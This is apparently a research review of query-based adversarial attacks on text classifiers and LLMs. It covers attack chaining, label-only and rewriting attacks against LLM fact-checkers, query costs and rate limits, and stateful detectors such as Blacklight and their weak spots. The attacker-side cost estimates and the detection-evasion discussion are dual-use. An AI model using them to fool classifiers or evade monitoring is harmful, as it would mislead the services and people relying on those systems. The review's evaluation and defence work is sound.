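Attacks that search differently succeed on different texts. Chen and colleagues use this difference in OASIS, which runs HQA-Attack first, then VIWHard, then TextHacker. Each attack starts from the original text and may use whatever remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The chain stops at the first text that fools the model and meets the limits on changed words and similarity. VIWHard can help only if HQA-Attack stops before using up the budget.

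In one example, HQA-Attack replaced the first word of a film review with "harshly", and VIWHard replaced it with "roughly". Both versions flipped DistilBERT's label but broke the quality rules. The chain then ran TextHacker, which used "coldly" and flipped the label without breaking the rules.

This table compares the best single attack in each test with the chain. Yahoo is a dataset of questions sorted into ten topics.

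| Victim model | SST-2 | AG News | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 36.5% → 52.3% | 59.1% → 60.3% | 76.1% → 79.8% | 81.4% → 85.2% |
| WordLSTM | 29.6% → 38.7% | 42.2% → 42.5% | 62.2% → 66.1% | 81.4% → 89.3% |
| DistilBERT | 43.8% → 44.8% | 32.5% → 36.8% | 55.6% → 61.2% | 73.9% → 75.1% |

The chain does better in all 12 tests, with a median gain of about four percentage points. The comparison slightly understates the chain's value to an attacker, who can't know in advance which single attack will do best on a new model.

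Chen and colleagues chose the order of attacks by testing chains of three on 100 MR reviews, using a local copy of BERT. They used a genetic algorithm because they considered it impractical to test every chain, but seven attacks give only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered chains. The algorithm starts with 30 chains and tests 30 in each of ten generations, so it can require 330 evaluations unless it stores its results. Testing all 210 chains would take at most 21 million queries, all to the local copy rather than the real target, and the attacker can reuse the chosen chain on other models and datasets.

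Chen and colleagues varied the query budget only in attacks on a large language model, but they varied the cap on changed words for DistilBERT as well, from 3% to 12%. On Yahoo, the chain had the highest success rate at almost every cap. On SST-2, the attacks' success rates were closer together. At a cap of 3%, an attack can change only sentences of at least 34 words, so a better search can make little difference there.

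## Does the trade-off differ for large language models?

A large language model (LLM) can serve as a classifier when prompted to label a review. In a zero-shot test, the model has not been trained for that task. A fine-tuned model, such as BERT in the tests so far, has been trained on labelled examples from the dataset. Attackers can also use language models to rewrite a whole text instead of swapping single words.

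### Small budgets against larger models

Guo and colleagues ran LBA, their label-only attack, against LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, two open models with seven billion parameters each, and against a model from OpenAI. Their paper usually calls this model GPT-4o, but the list of victim models gives "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20". The letters "tts" normally stand for text-to-speech, so it is unclear which model they attacked. These are the results at the smallest budgets:

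| Victim model | Yelp, 200 queries: success | Yelp: changed words | MR, 50 queries: success | MR: changed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.1% | 8.2% | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| Vicuna | 74.7% | 9.8% | 96.6% | 11.4% |
| LLaMA 2 | 63.1% | 12.9% | 89.6% | 14.9% |
| OpenAI model | 50.7% | 22.3% | 71.7% | 19.8% |

On Yelp, all three LLMs are harder to fool than BERT, and LBA has to change more words. In a review of average length (152 words in this study), LBA changes about 12 words for BERT, 20 for LLaMA 2 and 34 for the OpenAI model. On MR, only the OpenAI model is clearly harder to fool than BERT, and Vicuna is easier.

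As in the tests on BERT, the success rates depend only on LBA's random start. When LBA needs more queries to fool a model with random synonyms, it has fewer left for restoring the original words. This may be why the OpenAI model has both the lowest success rates and the highest shares of changed words.

Against BERT, larger query budgets mostly improved texts that already fooled the model. The OpenAI model still labels half of the Yelp reviews correctly after 200 queries, so more queries might also raise the success rate. Guo and colleagues tested the LLMs only at the smallest budgets, so their results don't show whether they would.

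Attacks on large language models can also produce unnatural text with few changes. LBA fooled LLaMA 2 by swapping two words in a 48-word restaurant review. The first swap turned "top notch" service into "top buttocks". The paper gives two versions of the second. In its text, "expeditious" replaces "prompt", which keeps the praise. In its table of examples, the replacement is "uneducated", which loses it.

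Yelp reviews altered to fool BERT seldom fool GPT-4o. When Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, it gave the original label to 94.7% of the reviews with which LBA had fooled BERT, and to 98.4% of the unaltered reviews. An attacker would therefore have to query the larger model. The texts that fooled the OpenAI model had an average USE similarity to the originals of only 0.77, compared with 0.93 for BERT, and the study's human readers saw only texts made for BERT. Some attacks on the OpenAI model may therefore have succeeded by changing the meaning of the review.

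### Does fine-tuning make a model harder to fool?

*PivotAttack* covers two much smaller LLMs, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. These are PivotAttack's success rates with 100 queries, with each model's accuracy before the attack in brackets:

| Dataset | BERT | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Gemma 3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 9.7% (96.5%) | 3.9% (98.3%) | 16.1% (89.0%) | 39.8% (81.7%) |
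| Amazon | 15.5% (94.2%) | 6.5% (97.1%) | 21.8% (88.5%) | 34.9% (79.7%) |
| SST-2 | 30.6% (98.6%) | 29.6% (95.8%) | 52.6% (85.3%) | 54.6% (61.0%) |
| MR | 47.5% (85.0%) | 32.1% (97.0%) | 44.1% (79.7%) | 62.2% (71.5%) |
| Yahoo | 39.7% (79.1%) | 46.2% (64.0%) | 93.5% (23.7%) | 88.7% (19.6%) |

Among the LLMs, the less accurate ones are generally easier to fool. The Yahoo results are an extreme case. Zero-shot Qwen2.5 can barely do the task even without an attack, reaching 23.7% accuracy on ten topics, where guessing would give 10%. Out of 1,000 questions, it answers 237 correctly, and the attack overturns about 222 of those, a success rate of 93.5%. The fine-tuned model answers 640 correctly, and the attack overturns about 296.

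Gemma 3's Yelp result is also suspicious. PivotAttack changed an average of 0.6% of the words, but one word is 0.75% of a 133-word review. Most successes must have needed just one swap, so many of the model's answers were probably unstable or close to the decision boundary.

Chen and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 with 1,000 queries and the same limits on changed words and similarity as in their DistilBERT tests. This table combines their Yelp results with those from *PivotAttack*:

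| Attack | Zero-shot: 100 queries | Zero-shot: 1,000 queries | Fine-tuned: 100 queries | Fine-tuned: 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 13.5% | 38.3% | 3.7% | 16.2% |
| VIWHard | 14.1% | 36.1% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| LeapAttack | 13.9% | 32.2% | 3.4% | 58.8% |
| TextHacker | 14.1% | 13.4% | 3.7% | 32.0% |
| TextHoaxer | 12.5% | 9.5% | 3.2% | 42.4% |
| HQA-Attack | not tested | 16.1% | not tested | 61.3% |
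| OASIS chain | not tested | 40.1% | not tested | 64.2% |

Fine-tuning makes the model harder to fool with 100 queries, but easier to fool with 1,000 when the attack is the OASIS chain, which runs three attacks in turn. The chain also succeeds more often against the fine-tuned model on Yahoo, at 56.5% of questions compared with 51.5% for the zero-shot model. But fine-tuning lowers the chain's success rate from 48.7% to 42.0% on SST-2 and from 60.4% to 41.2% on AG News.

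Attacks perform similarly against the fine-tuned model and DistilBERT, which were both trained on the dataset. On Yelp with 1,000 queries, LeapAttack, TextHoaxer and HQA-Attack do well against both models, while LimeAttack and VIWHard do poorly. Against the zero-shot model, however, LimeAttack and VIWHard are the best single attacks on all four datasets. An attack that looks efficient against BERT-style classifiers may therefore be a poor choice against a prompted LLM.

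The two studies' results differ too much to show the effect of 900 extra queries. On Yahoo, TextHacker fooled zero-shot Qwen2.5 on 93.1% of questions with 100 queries in one study, but on 14.2% with 1,000 queries in the other. The minimum similarity may explain part of the drop. A different prompt or model size may also explain part of it, since Chen and colleagues report neither.

Another result suggests that the numbers can shift for reasons unrelated to the attack. For comparison, Chen and colleagues chained the attacks that had done best individually in their preliminary test, starting with HQA-Attack. The chain succeeded on 49.5% of Yahoo questions against fine-tuned Qwen2.5, whereas HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 55.8%. A chain that starts with HQA-Attack and gives it the full budget should do at least as well as HQA-Attack alone. A difference of a few points between two attacks on this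 model is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Prompts, randomness and missing probabilities

The wording of a prompt could change how easily a model makes mistakes, but none of these studies compares several prompts for the same model. *PivotAttack* asks the model to answer 0 or 1 in its two-class tasks. Its Yahoo prompt includes worked examples, although the paper calls the test zero-shot.

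An LLM may also refuse to answer. *PivotAttack* excludes inputs that led to refusals, which makes the success rates cleaner but omits queries that would use up part of a real attacker's query budget without returning a label.

Randomness is a bigger problem for label-only attacks. LLMs usually draw their answers at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the likeliest answer. If a model gives one of two labels a probability of p at temperature 1, then at temperature T it returns that label with probability

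p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Guo and colleagues set the temperature of LLaMA 2 and Vicuna to 0.1. At that setting, a model that gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 practically always answers "positive", but one that gives it 0.55 still answers "negative" about 12% of the time. Label-only attacks use many of their queries on texts close to the decision boundary, where the less likely answer appears most often.

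An attack that stops at the first wrong label can mistake such an accident for a success. If each query has a probability r of returning a wrong label by chance, the probability of at least one wrong label in n queries is

1 − (1 − r)^n

For r = 1%, this probability is about 10% after ten queries and 63% after 100. An attacker who needs a text that works reliably has to send it several times. Sending every text five times would limit an attacker with a budget of 100 queries to 20 different texts. None of the studies measures how often an LLM changes its answer to an identical text, so we don't know how many of the published attacks would succeed again if the same text were resent.

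Studies also haven't measured how hiding probabilities from the attacker affects success against LLMs. Belde and colleagues let the attacker see scores in their tests on Llama 3, but the label-only tests on LLMs used other models, datasets and rules, so the difference in success doesn't show how much the scores helped.

These studies also cover only older and smaller models. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and none of the papers names a victim model released in 2026. The published success rates can't be used to estimate how a current model would do, because they show no clear trend to extend to newer models. Vicuna and LLaMA 2 are the same size, yet their Yelp success rates differ by 12 points, and fine-tuning makes Qwen2.5 easier or harder to fool depending on the test.

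### Why the share of changed words fails for rewrites

When a language model writes the altered text, it can reorder the sentence, merge words or add a clause. The share of changed words compares the two texts position by position, so it can be misleadingly high even when the edit is harmless. For example, the review from the first example could become "Totally estranged from reality, the characters are cast in impossibly contrived situations." This version has the same 12 words, but every word is in a different position, so the share of changed words is 100%.

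Studies of rewritten texts therefore report similarity scores instead. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) presents S2B2, an attack that generates new versions of a whole text and uses the victim model's class probabilities to find versions that fool it. With at most 1,000 queries per text, S2B2 succeeded on 81% to 84% of AG News articles and 62% to 67% of IMDB and Yelp reviews against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another model of the same generation. The average USE similarity to the original was between 0.65 and 0.74.

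Unlike Guo and colleagues, Moraffah and Liu regard class probabilities as the most common feedback from real services, and they give Microsoft Azure as an example. To measure what this feedback is worth, they kept the way of generating texts the same and varied the information available to the attack on BERT:

| Feedback | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 40.1% |
| Label only | 75.4% | 45.9% |
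| Probabilities, used to choose among finished texts | 77.3% | 52.3% |
| Probabilities, used to steer the rewriting | 81.2% | 62.2% |

Rewriting without any feedback already succeeds often, and seeing the label adds only about six points. Seeing probabilities adds as many as 16 more if the attack uses them to decide what to write next. The last row is somewhat doubtful because, according to the paper, this test had no penalty for low similarity, but its figures are identical to those from the main test, which had one.

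The rewrites that achieve high success rates without feedback may also change the meaning of the original text. On IMDB, their similarity to the originals averaged only 0.50. Moraffah and Liu found that a stronger similarity penalty made S2B2's texts more faithful but less successful as attacks.

Against BERT on Yelp reviews, the word-substitution attack LBA did better than S2B2, which rewrites whole texts, and needed less information. LBA succeeded on 97% of reviews with 200 queries and labels alone, at a similarity of 0.93. S2B2 succeeded on 67% with up to 1,000 queries and class probabilities, at a similarity of 0.71. The studies used different samples, and the similarity score may be higher for texts that keep most of the original words. Still, rewriting a whole text doesn't necessarily save queries. The S2B2 results also don't show how LLMs would fare, because Moraffah and Liu state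 that the attack doesn't work on generative models used as classifiers.

### Ten queries against fact-checking systems

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite political claims to attack four systems that look up evidence and then judge a claim true or false. The attacker saw only the verdict and had ten queries per claim.

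| System | Judges claims with | Accuracy before attack | Rewriting: success | Best word- or letter-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | GPT-4o mini | 82.4% | 40.3% | 2.2% |
| ICL | Qwen2-VL-72B | 71.2% | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| Perplexity | Sonar | 86.2% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| ClaimBuster | Older fact-matching service | 61.0% | 97.0% | 26.6% |

The attack reached 60% to 75% of its final success within four queries, and Bethany and colleagues estimate that going beyond ten would add less than two percentage points. The 97% for ClaimBuster is less meaningful than it looks because the system often replied that it lacked information, which the study counts as an error.

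The last column makes rewriting look better than a fair comparison might. The four competing attacks, including TextFooler, need probabilities, so they ran against a substitute model instead of the real target. They also had only ten queries. A claim averages 103 characters, or somewhat under 20 words, so TextFooler would normally use up ten queries before it finished ranking the words. Bethany and colleagues didn't test label-only word substitution, which could have queried the real systems directly.

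A version that never revised its instructions between attempts still succeeded on 15% to 36% of claims against the three LLM-based systems. The researchers conclude that rewriting itself accounts for most of the advantage. But this version also queried the real target, so the test can't separate the benefit of rewriting from that of direct access.

Chance could also account for some of the successes here. If a system gave a wrong verdict at random on 2% of queries, ten attempts would produce at least one wrong verdict for 18% of claims, close to the success rate against Perplexity. The study reports a single run and states that its margins of error exclude randomness in the models' output. Submitting each original claim ten times would have been a simple comparison.

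The ten queries also exclude calls to other language models. Each attempt needs one call to write the text and two to check its meaning and grammar, and a failed attempt needs one more call to revise the instructions. These can add almost 40 calls per claim.

### Do the rewritten claims still say the same thing?

By automatic measures, the successful rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning. Their average BERTScore was about 0.84, above the required 0.77, and they had to pass a GPT-4o check that the central claim was unchanged. But their text differed greatly from the originals. Against the three LLM-based systems, the rewrites were 44% to 54% longer and took 83 to 86 character edits. Their character similarity, as measured in BODEGA, would be only about 0.45, so BODEGA would score them poorly even if their meaning were intact.

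Automatic checks can miss a change in a claim's meaning. Successful rewrites used words such as "might" and "reportedly" more often than the originals did. "The senator reportedly opposed the bill" can be true even if the senator supported it, so a system that changes its verdict may be right. Three people helped set the similarity thresholds by judging 200 other pairs of claims, but no one checked the successful rewrites by hand. GPT-4o both wrote the texts and judged their meaning, so it may miss changes it introduced.

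Here is how the two rewriting studies compare:

| | S2B2 | Rewriting by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | Three LLM-based fact-checkers |
| Feedback | Class probabilities | True or false |
| Query limit | 1,000 | 10 |
| Success | 62% to 84% | 20% to 40% |
| Average similarity | 0.65 to 0.74 (USE) | 0.84 (BERTScore) |

The similarity scores come from different measures, so 0.84 doesn't prove that GPT-4o preserved the meaning better. The success rates aren't directly comparable either, because the tasks and victim models differ. But the much lower query limit shows that a capable language model can sometimes find a misleading version in a handful of attempts, without learning which words affect the victim model's output.

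The rewrites were also more predictable to a language model than the original claims, with an average perplexity of 73 to 111 instead of 207. A filter that flags unusually high perplexity, which word swaps usually cause, would therefore miss these texts.

Bethany and colleagues tried a different defence, in which GPT-4o simplifies each claim before the system checks it. This cut the success rate from 40.3% to 20.8% against Verifact, from 30.4% to 10.6% against ICL and from 20.0% to 10.4% against Perplexity. They don't report how simplification affects the verdicts on unaltered claims, where it may introduce errors.

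## How long does an attack take, and what does it cost?

The GPT-4o rewriting attack on fact-checkers sends at most ten queries per claim, but it can also make almost 40 calls to other language models. In that case, the query count covers only about a fifth of the calls. Word-substitution attacks also do work that the query count leaves out. Their wall-clock time has four parts:

- calls to the victim model
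- finding candidate words
- checking altered texts for similarity and grammar
- the search method's own computation

The query count is only a rough measure even of the first part, because a model can process many texts at once.

### Batches and rounds

A graphics processor (GPU) can usually classify a batch of 32 short texts in far less than 32 times the time it needs for one. An attack can use this speedup only if all 32 texts are ready before it sends the batch. In the pseudocode by Yoo and colleagues, greedy search collects every permitted one-word change before it picks the best, so it can send them all together. The next round has to wait for the results, because it starts from the text that scored best.

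The table applies this to the 20-word review with ten candidates per word and three swaps. A round is a group of queries the attacker can send at the same time. The last row shows a label-only attack that sends one text at a time, as LBA does when it improves its random start.

| Search method | Queries | Rounds | Batches of up to 32 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking (TextFooler) | 50 | 4 | 4 |
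| PWWS | 223 | 4 | 10 |
| Greedy search | 570 | 3 | 19 |
| Genetic algorithm, two generations | 1,190 | 2 | 38 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 3,160 | 3 | 100 |
| Label-only, one text at a time | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the attacker's own GPU, the time an attack takes depends mostly on the number and size of the batches. On a remote service that accepts many requests at once, it depends mostly on the number of rounds. If every reply takes half a second, greedy search could finish in 1.5 seconds, while the label-only attack would need 50 seconds, even though greedy search sends nearly six times as many queries.

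An attacker can often use fewer rounds by sending more queries. When HQA-Attack restores six of eight changed words, trying one restoration at a time, it needs between 8 and 35 queries, each in its own round. Sending all remaining restorations together in each round always takes 35 queries, but only seven rounds. In its pseudocode, BERT-Attack instead tests a word's candidates one at a time and stops at the first success, which saves queries but prevents batching.

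Lee and colleagues measured the effect of batching on their Bayesian optimisation attack, leaving out the final step that reduces the number of changed words. Against BERT on MR, the attack averaged 26 queries when it sent one text at a time, 28 when it sent the four most promising texts together, and 25 when it sent four promising texts that differed from one another. Success rates stayed between 87.1% and 88.5%. Sending four texts at a time means about seven rounds instead of 26. Against an LSTM on AG News, sending varied batches raised success from 73.5% to 83.2% and cut the average from 127 queries to 86.

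### Work outside the victim model

Looking up synonyms in WordNet takes very little time. Running a masked language model takes longer, but BERT-Attack needs only one run to get candidates for every position, because it leaves all the words visible. Masking each word separately would take one run per word.

Rare words take longer to attack because BERT splits them into pieces. A word with t pieces and K alternatives for each piece has K^t possible replacements, or 1,000 for three pieces with ten alternatives each. The attack must rank these combinations before trying the best ones. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) found that including such words raised the time per IMDB review from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds.

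Checking the candidates can take longer than querying the victim model, since similarity measures such as BERTScore also run a language model. If an attack checks 200 altered reviews and 20 pass, it runs the checking model on 200 texts and the victim model on 20, but only those 20 count as queries. A stricter threshold lowers the query count without reducing the number of checks.

The hashing attack by Maheshwary and colleagues ranks the words of the 20-word review with about 60 queries, but it also must compute 200 USE vectors. It saves time over querying the victim model with all 200 texts only if USE runs faster than that model.

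Most of the extra computation in Bayesian optimisation comes from refitting its statistical model, and searching the text in blocks keeps each refit small. The query budget for a block equals the number of replacements available in it, and the model uses at most about twice that many replies, or about 800 for a block with 400 replacements. Computation grows with the cube of the number of replies, so fitting 5,000 would take about 244 times as long as fitting 800. Each refit also starts from the previous settings and takes only three optimisation steps.

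Whether such an attack saves time depends on how slow the victim model is. Suppose a simple attack makes Q₁ queries, while a more elaborate one makes only Q₂ but needs extra computation lasting c per query. If each query takes time t and neither attack uses batches, the elaborate attack is faster when

c < t · (Q₁ − Q₂) / Q₂

On Yelp, against the large version of XLNet, PWWS averaged 1,107 queries and the Bayesian attack 485. The Bayesian attack is therefore faster if its extra computation per query takes less than 1.28 times as long as the query itself. In the comparison with TextFooler, TextFooler averaged 635 queries and the Bayesian attack 475, which lowers the limit to 0.34 times the length of a query.

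In Lee and colleagues' timings, the Bayesian attack fooled this model sooner than PWWS. Making fewer queries saves more time against a large victim model, because each query takes longer. Against a small, fast classifier, the Bayesian attack's own computation could cancel out the time saved.

### Measured running times

Two studies give running times for attacks on BERT. Maheshwary and colleagues report the total time in hours for 500 Yelp texts, which is converted to seconds per text in the table. The last column shows the time divided by the average number of queries.

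| Study | Attack | Seconds per text | Queries per text | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, IMDB | BERT-Attack | 16.0 | 454 | 35 |
| Li and colleagues, IMDB | TextFooler | 42.4 | 1,134 | 37 |
| Li and colleagues, IMDB | Genetic algorithm | 2,582 | 6,493 | 398 |
| Maheshwary and colleagues, Yelp | Attention and hashing | 7.2 | 366 | 20 |
| Maheshwary and colleagues, Yelp | PWWS | 21.6 | 1,014 | 21 |
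| Maheshwary and colleagues, Yelp | TextFooler | 18.0 | not given | – |
| Maheshwary and colleagues, Yelp | Genetic algorithm | 72.0 | not given | – |
| Maheshwary and colleagues, Yelp | Particle swarm | 518 | not given | – |

Query counts are missing where Maheshwary and colleagues timed an attack with WordNet candidates but counted its queries only with other candidates. Neither study reports the hardware used for its timings, so the times aren't comparable between the two.

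Query count is a good proxy for time when attacks do similar work per query. BERT-Attack and TextFooler take almost the same time per query, so BERT-Attack is faster mainly because it makes fewer queries. Li and colleagues also attribute its speed to not using a sentence encoder, but that can explain only a small part of the difference. The hashing attack and PWWS also take about the same time per query, so the USE vectors don't seem to have slowed the hashing attack much.

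The genetic algorithm is the exception, because on IMDB it makes 5.7 times as many queries as TextFooler but takes 61 times as long. At these speeds, 1,000 reviews would take 4.4 hours with BERT-Attack, 12 hours with TextFooler and 30 days with the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm's query count comes from only 50 reviews, but a small sample is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in time per query.

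Li and colleagues attribute the genetic algorithm's slowness to the language model it uses to score altered texts as it searches. Maheshwary and colleagues' timings fit this explanation. They ran the attacks with PWWS's search space, which checks only parts of speech, and the genetic algorithm took just four times as long as TextFooler. Different texts and code may also have contributed to the smaller gap.

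Wherever both figures are available, attacks rank in the same order by time as by queries. The reversal between greedy search and the label-only attack was calculated, and neither study timed that pair. But the percentage reduction can differ between queries and time. Maheshwary and colleagues say their attack uses 75% fewer queries on average and is 50% faster, although their own timings show it taking at least 60% less time than every competitor.

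*Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models* (2021) also reports that its attack ran 8 to 12 times faster than the competing methods on BERT and XLNet, depending on the dataset. These ratios carry over to other machines better than times in seconds do, but they still depend on how well each program uses batches.

More recently, in 2025, Belde and colleagues needed roughly 30 minutes for each combination of attack, model and dataset on NVIDIA V100, A100, A10 or A30 GPUs. With 1,000 texts per dataset, that is about 1.8 seconds per text. This is only a rough average, because word-by-word ranking against DistilBERT took more than eight times as many queries on IMDB as on short film reviews. Their attacks also use a simple WordNet replacement step, so we can't infer from this figure how long an attack with slow similarity checks would take on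 the same hardware.

### What would a paid service charge?

For a language model that charges by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long, the cost of an attack is

cost = queries × tokens per query × price per token

A Yelp review of 157 words has about 210 tokens, and a short instruction might add 50. Prices differ between models and change often, so this example assumes a price of $2 per million input tokens. A 260-token query then costs $0.00052.

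In the BERT benchmark on Yelp with HowNet candidates, successful attacks averaged 344 queries with importance ranking and 62,346 with particle swarm. The results below are calculated from these counts, not measured in an attack on a large language model. The last two columns assume limits of 60 and 6,000 requests a minute.

| Attack | Texts | Cost | Time at 60 a minute | Time at 6,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
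| Importance ranking | 1 | $0.18 | 6 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Particle swarm | 1 | $32 | 17 hours | 10 minutes |
| Importance ranking | 1,000 | $179 | 4 days | 57 minutes |
| Particle swarm | 1,000 | $32,420 | 2 years | 7 days |

At $0.20 per million tokens, every cost in the table falls to a tenth. The two averages cover only successful attacks, so failed ones add to the total. A reply of one or two tokens adds little, but a model that reasons before answering can cost much more. If it writes 500 tokens per query and the service charges $10 per million for them, a query costs $0.0055, nearly 11 times what it costs without the reasoning.

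The most expensive search may not succeed more often. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Yelp, particle swarm and Bayesian optimisation had the same success rate, but at the assumed price, particle swarm would cost $45 per review and Bayesian optimisation $0.15.

The times in the table are minimums, because an attack also has to wait for replies between rounds. If each reply takes half a second, a label-only attack that sends 200 texts one after another takes 100 seconds, even if the service has no rate limit. The wait matters less in an attack on 1,000 reviews, because the attacker can send queries for one review while waiting for replies about another. A token limit can also slow the attack if it is below 1.56 million tokens a minute, which is what 6,000 queries a minute use.

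For a single review, the first obstacle is usually access. Importance ranking doesn't work if the service returns only labels, and an account limited to 100 requests a day would spread the 344 queries over four days, whatever the attacker is willing to pay. Time is also a problem with particle swarm, which takes 17 hours for one review under the lower limit.

The rate limit is the main obstacle to attacking 1,000 reviews with importance ranking. Many attackers could afford the $179, but the attack would take four days at 60 requests a minute. At 6,000 a minute, it would take about an hour. Particle swarm is impractical at the lower limit because it would take two years. At the higher limit it would take a week, and the $32,420 cost is probably a bigger deterrent than the wait.

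A defender with a local copy of the model has no request limit and pays only for computing time. In tests by Maheshwary and colleagues, particle swarm took 72 hours to attack 500 reviews. If that run used one GPU rented at an assumed $2 an hour, it would cost $144, or about 29 cents per review. BERT is far smaller than most models behind paid services, so auditing a large language model locally would cost more.

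## Can the stream of queries give an attacker away?

A service that hosts a classifier receives every text an attacker sends, including the failed attempts. The attacker's texts resemble one another far more closely than ordinary users' texts do. When TextFooler ranks the words of a 20-word review, it sends 20 versions, each with a different word missing, so any two share 18 words in the same order. TextFooler then sends versions that differ from one another only in the replacement for one word.

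Unlike detectors that read a single text, stateful detection can use this pattern because it compares each new query with a record of past ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) developed such a detector for images in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. It turns each image into a vector and measures the distance to the nearest earlier vectors.

### Fingerprints for images

Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, made the comparison much faster. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, their detector works as follows:

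1. It adds a secret random offset to the pixel values and rounds them coarsely, so that tiny changes mostly disappear.
2. It moves a window of 20 values along the image one step at a time, which gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
3. It converts each segment into a hash, a string of bits that looks random and that nobody can practically convert back.
4. It sorts the hashes as numbers and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint.
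5. It searches the stored fingerprints for one that shares more than 25 of the 50 hashes. If it finds one, it rejects the query.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 segments, so the two fingerprints stay almost identical. Let N be the number of segments, D the number that differ between two images, S the size of the fingerprint and T the threshold. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of the paper, show that the probability of an alarm is at most

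Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k = T + 1, …, S

With the settings above, this limit is about 99.8% if 70% of the segments match, 44% if half match and 0.1% if 30% match. The detector therefore separates near-copies from different images quite sharply.

In tests with eight attacks on four image datasets, Blacklight detected every attack. It usually needed two to eight queries, and up to 42 for the slowest attack. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

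### Three attacks on one text dataset

For text, Li and colleagues replace each word with its vector, round the numbers, and then hash overlapping segments as before. They call this an initial design and tested it on IMDB reviews:

| Attack | Success without detector | Average queries without detector | Queries flagged | Queries to detection | Success with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 86% | 537 | 99.7% | 2 | 0% |
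| TextFooler | 100% | 669 | 99.7% | 2 | 0% |
| Label-only genetic algorithm | 100% | 4,642 | 99.9% | 2 | 0% |

The detector also flagged 0.49% of ordinary reviews.

These are excellent results, but the evidence on text is limited to one dataset of long reviews and three attacks in their standard form, none of which tries to avoid detection. On images, Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence.

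Short texts are probably harder to monitor. If each segment covers five words, a 215-word review has 211 segments, and one swap changes at most five of them, so 98% still match. A 20-word review has only 16 segments, and a swap in the middle leaves 11 unchanged, or 69%, which is much closer to a threshold of one half. Shorter segments would leave more matches but would also match common phrases such as "one of the best films".

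*Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* (Maghsoudimehrabani, Azmoodeh and colleagues) presents Stateful Query Analysis, a stateful detector designed specifically for text. It is meant to stop an attack while the attacker is still testing versions of a text.

### What about users who edit and resubmit?

The false-alarm rate of 0.49% was measured on separate reviews, not on people's revisions of their own drafts. Replacing one word in a long draft leaves nearly all its segments unchanged, so Blacklight would almost certainly reject the new version. Such false alarms may be rare on a film review site, but they would happen very often on a forum whose filter asks people to rephrase their posts.

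The image tests are only a rough comparison for text. Among 80,000 Flickr photos found with the same keyword, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.37% over 20 keywords, and for frames from YouTube videos it was 1.74%. Consecutive frames look alike to a person, but small movements can change pixels throughout the picture. Edited versions of a text keep most of the same words, so their false-alarm rate is likely to be much higher.

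Li and colleagues removed identical images before both measurements. A real service also receives exact copies, such as when an app repeats a request after a lost connection or when thousands of people share the same post. The service can safely answer these copies with the stored reply, because an attacker learns nothing new from it.

Even a false-alarm rate of half a percent produces many false alarms on a busy service. Suppose a service receives a million ordinary reviews a day, plus one TextFooler attack of 669 queries. At the measured rates, the detector flags about 667 of the attack's queries and 4,900 ordinary reviews, so only about one alarm in eight is correct. Rejecting the flagged query is therefore a better response than closing the account. Li and colleagues chose to reject queries partly because a false alarm then does little harm.

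The number of alarms could be misleading, though, because all 667 of the attack's alarms involve versions of the same review, while accidental matches are usually scattered. A service could tolerate a few similar texts and act only when many accumulate. A limit of ten versions per text would let most people finish editing but stop TextFooler before it had ranked the words of a 20-word review. Li and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

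Any threshold involves a compromise between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rate for a given false-alarm rate, which depend on how the detector represents its inputs. They also note that defenders usually choose the representation and the threshold by hand, according to what works in tests.

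Attackers who adapt can defeat many earlier stateful detectors, according to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024). The paper's detector links each query to the most similar earlier one and examines the whole network of links. In the paper's tests, it was faster and more effective than existing detectors.

### What does the record cost?

An image fingerprint takes at most 1.6 kilobytes, and Li and colleagues estimate that storing fingerprints for a million queries takes about two gigabytes. Text fingerprints are smaller because they contain fewer hashes, but they save little space over storing the text itself, since a 215-word review takes only about 1.2 kilobytes.

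The main advantage of fingerprints is speed. Comparing one large image directly with a million others took 23 minutes in the 2020 tests. With a million stored fingerprints, Blacklight needed 4 to 8 milliseconds for a small image, while the classifier itself took 50 milliseconds. Two earlier detectors took 3.4 and 12 seconds. These times are for images, but the lookup works the same way for text.

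The 2020 version suggests clearing the record every day or two. This lowers the chance that a new text will match a stored one by accident, and it shortens the time the service keeps data derived from its users' texts. Clearing is hardly needed to save storage, because 30 days of records at a million queries a day would take less than 50 gigabytes.

### Do attacks with 1,000 queries escape detection?

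Moraffah and Liu claim that current defences based on the number of queries won't detect their rewriting attack, S2B2. The attack sends 20 texts in each of up to 50 rounds, or up to 1,000 in total. They argue that these defences can't detect word-level attacks with similar budgets, so they won't detect S2B2 either.

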